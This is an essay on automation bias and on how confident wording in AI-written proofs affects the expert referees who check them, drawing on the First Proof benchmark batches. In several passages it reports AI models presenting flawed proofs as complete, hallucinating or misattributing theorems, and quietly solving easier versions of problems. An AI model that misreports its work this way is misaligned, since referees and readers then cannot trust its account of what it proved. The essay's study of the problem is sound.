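Well before today's AI chatbots, psychologists found that people tend to trust confident advisers more. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students judge two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated and the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser and thought he knew more. Price and Stone called this tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. It is often a sensible rule, because people who know more tend to be more confident.

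Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was sure of it. According to the British Psychological Society, people first believed the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) explain that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

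Readers who catch enough errors could learn to trust confident wording less. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this, with feedback after each of 50 questions. When the AI used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 questions, and participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. For the last 30 questions, the AI again used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, but participants made the right choice only 86% of the time.

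Participants had overcorrected. Every confident answer in those last 30 questions was right, and participants rarely relied on hedged ones, so most of their mistakes were probably refusals to trust confident answers. Seeing the AI's errors had made people trust it less in general and made them worse at using its wording to judge its answers. The same could happen with proofs, where one exposed error might make a referee distrust everything the model writes.

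### When errors are rarely discovered

A reader can correct for a source's overconfidence only after learning about its errors, which usually takes work. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could learn that an adviser was wrong. In their second study, 377 participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs, received advice from a fictional adviser and could then revise their guesses. Some advisers said they were about 95% confident and others about 30%. In each group, half the advisers were always right and half were always wrong.

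When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they rated confident but wrong advisers lowest, as Tenney's work predicts. How far they followed the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no clear difference. Without feedback, accuracy had no effect, and participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure but 60% towards an unconfident one's. They rated the confident advisers as only slightly more credible, so confidence may influence people more than they admit.

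A third group could buy the feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most a photograph could earn. Participants with a confident adviser bought it an average of 0.63 times in five chances, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unconfident adviser. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that confidence makes people check less. But the feedback arrived after the final guess, so buying it was more like looking into an adviser's record than checking a line of a proof.

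Readers might be slow to correct their trust in a model's proofs. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the proofs are flawed and that a reader finds the error in one flawed proof out of five. After 20 proofs, there is an 82% chance that the reader has found no errors, although on average one of the 20 is flawed. If confident wording reduced checking as much as it did in Sah and colleagues' study, and the reader found proportionally fewer errors, that chance would rise to 92%, and the reader would typically take longer to learn that the confidence was unwarranted.

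### From short answers to long proofs

Hedges should be more useful to experts than to these participants. A mathematician who reads "I have not checked this step" can check it, whereas Steyvers's readers could not improve on an answer they knew was doubtful. Boosters may also do experts less harm, since all 12 mathematicians in the Loughborough study rejected a false claim that the proof stated without hedging.

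*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But the effect seems to depend on people seeing the subject as uncertain, as they do with stock prices and sports results. Mathematicians expect a correct proof to be certain, so confident wording may not make them suspicious.

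Referees also have more at stake than people answering trivia questions, but that may not be enough to make them more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports three studies in which people who received wrong AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident. Paying participants for accuracy did not significantly weaken that effect. These studies did not vary the wording of the advice, and the participants were not judging their own field.

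The participants who had to pay for feedback are probably the best comparison for a busy referee, who can find out whether a lemma is true but might need an afternoon to do it. Referees' expertise protects them on the lemmas they check. Tone could matter more when they decide which lemmas to check, and no experiment on AI answers has tested experts making that choice.

A further problem is that a proof has many steps and may need many hedges. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran the closest experiment to this case in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They showed 192 people AI answers to medical questions with either no uncertainty score or scores for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check facts elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People seem to have used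 the scores in place of their own checking, and a referee might similarly treat every step without a hedge as safe.

Even if a model's hedges on single steps are perfectly calibrated, a referee could underestimate the risk of an error somewhere in the proof. If a proof has 200 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, no single step would warrant a hedge, but the whole proof would have only an 82% chance of being sound. A referee would therefore need the model's confidence in the whole proof as well as in each step.

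## Automation bias: pilots and doctors who followed wrong machine advice

Most participants in the wording experiments judged answers outside their own field, with little at stake. Pilots and doctors use machine advice in their own work, and they also follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice even though available information contradicts it, for example by shutting down a healthy engine after a false alarm. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

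### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. For half the students, an aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

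Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed the correct information. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet on average the students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

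The aid still improved their overall performance.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If these rates stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. But this calculation gives every event equal weight. A referee's main job is to catch flawed proofs, and an aid like this would make referees worse at it.

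Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is another reason to be cautious about referees' own accounts of how they check proofs.

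### Radiologists and planted AI ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the radiologists' accuracy by experience.

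| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI rating was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave only partial protection, and even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital could not tell from those cases alone which radiologists would catch the AI's mistakes. The table compares right advice with wrong advice but doesn't compare either with no AI, so part of each gap in accuracy could be due to correct ratings helping the radiologists.

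A study published in July 2026 did include unaided readings. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (AuntMinnieEurope) attributes it to a group led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham. The test set had 60 mammograms. In 14 of them the AI missed a cancer, and in another 14 it raised a false alarm (Hall, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, 2026). When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time.

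Looking less at some areas can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and became more accurate. This saves effort when the AI marks the right places, but a cancer it misses is then in the area that radiologists examine least, like an error in a lemma that a referee skips as routine.

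The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. In a study from Milan described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

### Doctors with ChatGPT

A language model's advice comes in sentences, so it resembles a written proof more than a rating does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

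Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, plus or minus about 6. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the errors did no harm on the other cases, the loss on the affected ones would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

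The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may again reflect the benefit of good advice. The trial varied whether the advice was correct but not how fluently it was written, although NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap".

Evidence from ordinary medical practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked whether specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how doctors respond to a wrong assessment, because copying a few wrong assessments might not change the notes enough for a classifier to detect.

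### Three explanations

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of research on automation, attributed the errors mainly to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling, and may even look at a display that contradicts the machine without taking it in. If this is right, general warnings and reminders should do little, because people are not choosing to be careless. Practice and accountability should also have limited effects. Making the contradictory information impossible to overlook should help more.

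Another possibility is that people defer to the machine because they think it knows more than they do. If so, warnings about its errors and training that improves their own skills should both reduce their deference. Holding them accountable might not help, because someone who believes the machine knows better has good reason to follow it when the stakes are high.

People may also treat the machine as a colleague who shares responsibility for the task, and so make less effort. In that case, making them personally accountable should help most. Adding a second human might not help at all, because it would divide responsibility further.

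Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Mosier and colleagues tested accountability with professional pilots. The table also includes results from the first simulator experiment and the trial in Pakistan, neither of which had a comparison group without the warning or the training.

| Remedy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
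| Warning that the aid could be wrong | Students | They still followed about 65% of wrong instructions |
| Telling them they must verify every instruction | Students | No significant reduction in either kind of error |
| Showing the word "Verify" with each instruction | Students | No significant effect |
| Explaining both kinds of error and how to avoid them | Students | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six; omission errors did not fall |
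| Adding a second person to monitor the instruments | Students | No significant effect |
| Making people accountable for their performance | Pilots | No significant effect |
| A 20-hour course on AI | Doctors | Planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points |

Inattention best explains the simulator results. Students followed an aid that they knew to be fallible, and reminders to check did not help. Skitka also gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer indicated a problem in one engine and the gauges indicated a problem in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. They mostly chose according to the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Responses to two similar scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka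 concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the instruments, rather than checking them and trusting the computer more. But the written scenarios removed several pressures at once, since students had no joystick to hold and no other task to distract them.

Deference probably matters more in radiology, because a mammogram can leave a reader unsure even after a careful look, while anyone can see whether a gauge is in the red zone. This fits Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's finding that a famous name swayed mathematicians only when the argument left them in doubt. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. They did worst when the AI was wrong.

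The evidence for shared responsibility is mostly correlational. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. Dratsch has suggested that making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America, but the pilot results suggest that this feeling may be hard to produce.

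### From cockpits to referees

A referee could make both kinds of error with an AI-written proof. The referee would make something much like a commission error by accepting a false lemma because it is stated in the proof, when a simple example would refute it. Skipping a lemma because nothing in the text marks it as difficult would be an omission error.

Referees will probably do better than the pilots and students. Most of the machines in these experiments gave a verdict without an argument, while a proof sets out its reasoning, so a reader can in principle determine whether it is correct from the text and known results. A radiologist can study an image for an hour and still be unsure. Referees also have only one task, judging the proof, whereas the students had to keep a joystick on target while they watched the gauges.

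Checking a proof takes far more work than checking a gauge. The students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but most of the time they did not act on what it showed. A referee may need an afternoon to check a single lemma, and has no independent, reliable instrument that shows when the proof is wrong.

Medical studies suggest that giving reasons for AI advice may not help doctors judge it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

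Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers only the cases in which either the physician's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both.

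| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the model's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Support from a source was generally a useful sign, since the model was right on 93% of the questions for which most of the physicians saw such support and on 66% of the others. But physicians who saw support became more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a lower threshold for accepting advice than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Inattention cannot fully explain it, because the physicians had to assess the sources before giving a final answer. However, the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so wrong answers with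 plausible sources may have been harder to recognise as wrong.

A flawed proof can have the same effect if most of its steps are sound and its references are real. A referee who checks several of them and finds no errors has some reason to trust the rest, but may also trust the one bad step.

None of these studies shows that a confident tone caused the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but identified no study that tested this directly. The simulator aid gave brief instructions, and Dratsch's radiologists saw only a suggested category. People made serious errors with almost no prose to persuade them, so a more modest tone in AI-written proofs might leave much of the over-reliance in place.

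The experiments apply more directly to referees who ask an AI system to check a paper. A report of no errors gives the referee a verdict, much as the AI in Taib's study did when it failed to flag a cancer. If referees responded as the radiologists did, they would look less closely at the pages where the system had missed an error. A "checked in Lean" label could have a similar effect on readers who do not ask what the check covered.

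## First Proof: mathematicians referee AI-written proofs

In 2026 a group of mathematicians ran three tests, called First Proof, in which specialists judged whole research proofs written by AI systems. The problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but had not published the solutions, so no system could look up the answers. The specialists caught many confidently written errors, including some that would have been hard for an outsider to spot. They worked under better conditions than most journal referees, and the checking took them a lot of time.

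### February: ten questions and one week

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from its organisers' own research. Most are lemmas, smaller results needed for a larger theorem, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The 11 organisers released the questions in early February and invited anyone to try AI systems on them while the answers stayed encrypted until 13 February.

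The organisers ran their own tests on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the models gave confident proofs for every problem, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. This slightly overstates the models' confidence. On question 6, Gemini claimed a proof but became vague where it needed to complete the argument, while ChatGPT said it could not answer and offered a correct partial result. On question 2, some attempts solved an easier version of the problem, and only some of those acknowledged the change.

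The prompt may explain part of the tone. It required "a rigorous and complete answer" in the style of the mathematical literature, where authors rarely hedge. A model that followed this instruction would sound like a published paper whether or not its mathematics was correct.

Some of the errors were elementary. Question 8 asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. The two best attempts handled the corners correctly and then had to join the pieces. One assumed that the edges and corners could be surrounded by non-overlapping regions, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, who had set the question, knew there must be a gap because the proof contained no discussion of whether its choices at edges and corners were compatible. He still found the error only "after a careful reading". This fits Tao's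 description of AI mistakes as hard to spot but stupid once found.

### OpenAI's proof of problem 2

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. OpenAI had at first believed its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but now thought it was wrong because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

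OpenAI did not say which step failed. But in the organisers' commentary, Paul Nelson of Aarhus University, who set the problem, analyses ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best attempt at it. The problem asks whether a single function W works for a whole family of cases, meaning that in each case some second function V makes a certain integral nonzero. ChatGPT chose a suitable W and reduced the problem to a simpler integral, as Nelson's own proof does. It then had to show that this integral is not zero, which Nelson calls the key point.

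The contributions to an integral can cancel. ChatGPT tried to choose V so that all the nonzero contributions were equal, which would rule out cancellation. Nelson saw from the simplest case that this plan could not work, because there the integral is a Gauss sum, which adds numbers of equal size that point in different directions. One small Gauss sum has four terms of length 1, at angles of 36°, 72°, 288° and 324°. They add up to √5, about 2.24. The total is not zero, but the terms partly cancel, and a proof has to deal with that.

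Nelson then looked for the first line where ChatGPT claimed more about V than is generally true. He found it in what ChatGPT called a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which was supposed to supply a V that is zero outside a certain region. No such V exists, because multiplying the input of V by a scalar changes its value only by a nonzero factor, so V cannot be nonzero at a point and zero at that point's scalar multiples.

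The word "standard" is a booster, and here it described the false step. Nelson found the error because he had already solved the problem and knew where the difficulty lay and which special case to try, not because he distrusted the word. A referee who knew the area less well might have accepted the "standard" result as background.

OpenAI's change of mind shows that a wrong proof can get past a first check by capable people who want it to be right, but not that tone was the reason. The company called the work "a fast sprint", and its staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. They also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style", so some of the polish came from a separate process.

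### Aletheia's four missing answers

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The developers ran two versions without human help, and neither answered problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. On these, Aletheia either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time. The developers had designed it to filter out its own doubtful answers because experts have limited time for checking. They suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more accurate.

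| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer |

Nine of the 12 answers were therefore acceptable, if the disputed one counts. The filter had a drawback, because OpenAI's model produced likely correct proofs of problems 4 and 6, although with some human guidance. The filter also let errors through. An automated review judged version A's proof of problem 7 fixable, and the system revised it, but the final proof still relied on a rule about Euler characteristics without the finiteness conditions the rule needs. Like the line about continuous functions in the first section, the proof used a true rule where it might not apply.

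The disagreement over problem 8 was about how much detail a proof needs. Three outside specialists had judged version B's proof correct before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then had doubts, so the team asked more people and ended up with five votes for "correct" and two for "incomplete". The doubts concerned the step that extends the smoothing from the corners to the edges, the same step where the proofs in the organisers' own tests had failed. None of the seven found an error. One who voted "correct" thought it "reasonable to count it as a correct proof", while one who voted "incomplete" thought it "fair to object that more detail is needed".

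These experts agreed about the mathematics but had different standards for accepting a proof. If the team had stopped after the first three opinions, it would have recorded a unanimous verdict.

### June: 39 anonymous submissions

Between them, Google and OpenAI had at least partly solved eight of the ten February problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. But nobody had formally graded the proofs, and outsiders could not be sure how much human help the systems had received. For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

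First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to develop and check an answer. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that referees could not tell which system had written a solution, though they knew that all the solutions came from AI. The referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them read each solution.

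Referees gave each solution one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that any disagreement was about style, and "minor revisions" that the solution needed only small corrections. "Major revisions" meant that fixing a flaw would take significant work, and "reject" that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to consider whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction. The editors also said that a comprehensible, correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was.

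| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The total is 39 rather than 40 because a technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. The 17 solutions with one of the top two grades covered seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the count of seven combines the successes of all four systems, and that no single system scored 70%.

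Most of the unsuccessful solutions contained no warning that they had failed. The editors rejected 22 solutions or sent them back for major revisions, and according to their summaries, only five of these included a statement that they were partial. Three of the five came from Momus, whose developers said that a software fault had inserted disclaimers into some of its outputs. One of those three was labeled partial at the start but then written as if it were complete. None of the five came from ChatGPT, whose prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The summaries may leave out some hedges, but they support the first claim in the chain, that models usually write flawed proofs as confidently as sound ones. They also suggest that a prompt can encourage this.

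Referees mostly agreed about the rejections, and their disagreements tended to be between neighbouring grades. One referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions. Its solution to problem 8 was a harder case because it used a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time working out how to prove it. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

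### Easy steps in detail, hard steps in a phrase

The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions gave meticulous detail on the routine parts of an argument and little on the hardest parts. Sometimes a solution appealed to "standard arguments" for a key step, or cited papers that did not contain the result. In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz reports that Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the editors, called this an unusual "texture".

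All the referees rejected ChatGPT's solution to problem 8, although they found the writing "generally lucid and readable". ChatGPT covered the easy material at length, but for the crucial step it wrote only a vague paragraph, stating that the claim followed by standard arguments. Those arguments are not sufficient. In the same paragraph, it cited several important works in the field, but none of them was relevant to the claim.

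Problem 3 shows how a citation can act as a booster. Suppose that several coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The problem asks for which values of p the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Values that fail are easy to find. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, one head gives a total of only 0.33, so at least two heads are needed, and the chance of that is 35.2%, less than the required 40%.

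The difficult part is proving that the inequality holds when p is small. The mathematicians who set the problem could do this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it for every p up to 1/3 might be as hard as a conjecture then open for almost 40 years. The UCLA system correctly found the values for which the inequality fails. For the others, it relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers. Neither lemma seems to appear in those papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. ChatGPT's solution used a similar pair of lemmas, and even a slightly weaker version of one of these would have settled another open conjecture.

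A specialist could be suspicious of such a result because it is too good. Other errors were less obvious. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for *almost* every one. In a building with two sealed rooms, for example, a process that starts in room A stays there and has an invariant measure there, and the same is true of room B. Under the measure for room A, almost every starting point is in room A. A theorem that holds for almost every starting point under that measure may fail in room B, so it cannot rule out the second measure.

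ChatGPT had called this the "key point" of its argument and claimed a complete proof. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. The two versions of the theorem differ by one word, so a referee who checked only that the cited theorem existed could easily miss the error.

On problem 4, ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, and one wrote that the submission "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

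Wording of this kind also appeared in correct proofs. In its correct solution to problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results "standard" when they came from recent papers. All four systems solved problem 7 correctly, though they explained well-known facts at length and less familiar ones more briefly. A sudden loss of detail is a good reason to check a step, as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said, but it doesn't mean the step is wrong.

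### What helped the referees

The referees' verdicts did not depend only on the quality of the prose. They rejected ChatGPT's readable solution to problem 8, and gave its solution to problem 6 the top grade although one of them called it "not well written". They also noticed that the boosters "exactly" and "strictly" appeared in unnatural places in a rejected solution to problem 9. These cases are substantial evidence against the fear that confident prose overwhelms experts.

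But the referees had advantages that a journal referee usually lacks. They had set aside two days and received modest research funding for the work. Each problem had a known solution, and some reports compare a submission with it. Some referees also compared different systems' attempts at the same problem. They could ask each other about the mathematics, and they knew that AI had written every submission. The editors had told them to give most weight to correctness, and a second or third referee might catch what the first missed.

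The organisers had no way to measure how many errors the referees missed. If every referee overlooked the same mistake, the solution would count as a success. The 22 failures show that experts can catch confidently worded errors, but the catch rate is unknown because some of the 17 successes may be unsound. Nobody varied the wording either, so the results don't show whether the referees would have been faster or more accurate with hedged versions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a small test in which an AI grader caught eight of ten invalid First Proof solutions and missed two that presented wrong mathematics in a rigorous-looking format.

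The checking also took 60 days of expert time, with thirty referees working for two days, or about a day and a half for each solution. ChatGPT produced its ten solutions for $117 in total. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", and the organisers had found some of the February proofs nearly impossible to vet. One referee judged the UCLA system's proof of problem 6 essentially flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

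Originality can be harder to judge than correctness. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." In June, three correct solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting it. One referee was evidently Schwartz himself, who was almost certain to recognise the argument, but a journal cannot count on having such a referee.

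### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a wrong proof instead of a blank page. The organisers changed this for the third batch, which tested five systems on ten new problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a blank or a result that the system acknowledged was partial scored zero. An incorrect proof could score below zero, so the evaluation now took account of the time experts spend reading one.

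The incentive is easiest to see with only two scores, +1 for a correct proof and −1 for a wrong one. If a system's proof has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If a correct proof earns one point, a wrong proof loses k points, and a blank scores zero, then a proof with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). Submitting it is better than leaving a blank only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 1/2 when a wrong proof loses one point.

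| Penalty for a wrong proof | Submit only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The right penalty depends on how much a wrong proof harms its readers. A penalty of 1 treats the harm from one wrong proof as equal to the benefit of one correct proof. A mathematician who thinks it takes three correct proofs to make up for the time lost on a wrong one should set the penalty at 3. They would then want to see only proofs with at least a 75% chance of being right. Referees could also give scores between −1 and 1, so the actual rule was to submit a proof whenever its expected score was above zero.

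None of this helps unless a system can estimate its own chance of being right, which developers can try to train it to do. First Proof's (2026) results, announced on 14 October, suggest that systems differed greatly in how selective they were about what they submitted. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, had major errors in every solution it submitted. Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and received zero for each of those five.

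| System | Correct solutions | Problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 |
| MerLean | 4 | 0 |
| Siege | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize | 0 | 0 |

Siege got three of the five problems it answered right (60%), while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got 70% right. With so few answers, this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that declining half the problems made Siege's remaining answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. Declining them may still have been the right choice. Because a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, answering the other five would have raised Siege's total only if it had got at least three of them right. ProofCouncil missed only one of the ten problems, so it solved at least four of the five that Siege declined.

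In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness. ProofCouncil had the most correct solutions, yet a third of its responses received a negative average score, and First Proof described the systems' exposition as "generally weak". Tao's description of AI proofs as superficially flawless does not fit these solutions well. They may still have sounded confident, but the referees could recognize poor writing and still accept the mathematics.

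First Proof announced in a headline that the best systems solved "up to 9/10" problems, a count that gives no credit for declining to answer. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each of five problems and a 30% chance of solving each of the other five. On average, it will solve 6 problems if it answers all ten and 4.5 if it answers only the first five. But if each wrong proof loses a point, its expected score is 2 for answering all ten and 4 for answering only the first five. A developer that wants a good headline therefore still has a reason to make its system submit proofs that are probably wrong.

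## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: errors that internal review missed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day. First Proof had recruited 30 referees for 39 solutions, but no such panel was in place for OpenAI's manuscripts. Later that month, the developers of an AI checker called OSVerify reported that it had found a mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints they gave it. A confident tone may have helped to hide these errors, but the number of manuscripts and the shortage of readers explain at least as well why they were missed.

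### A general warning and many flat claims

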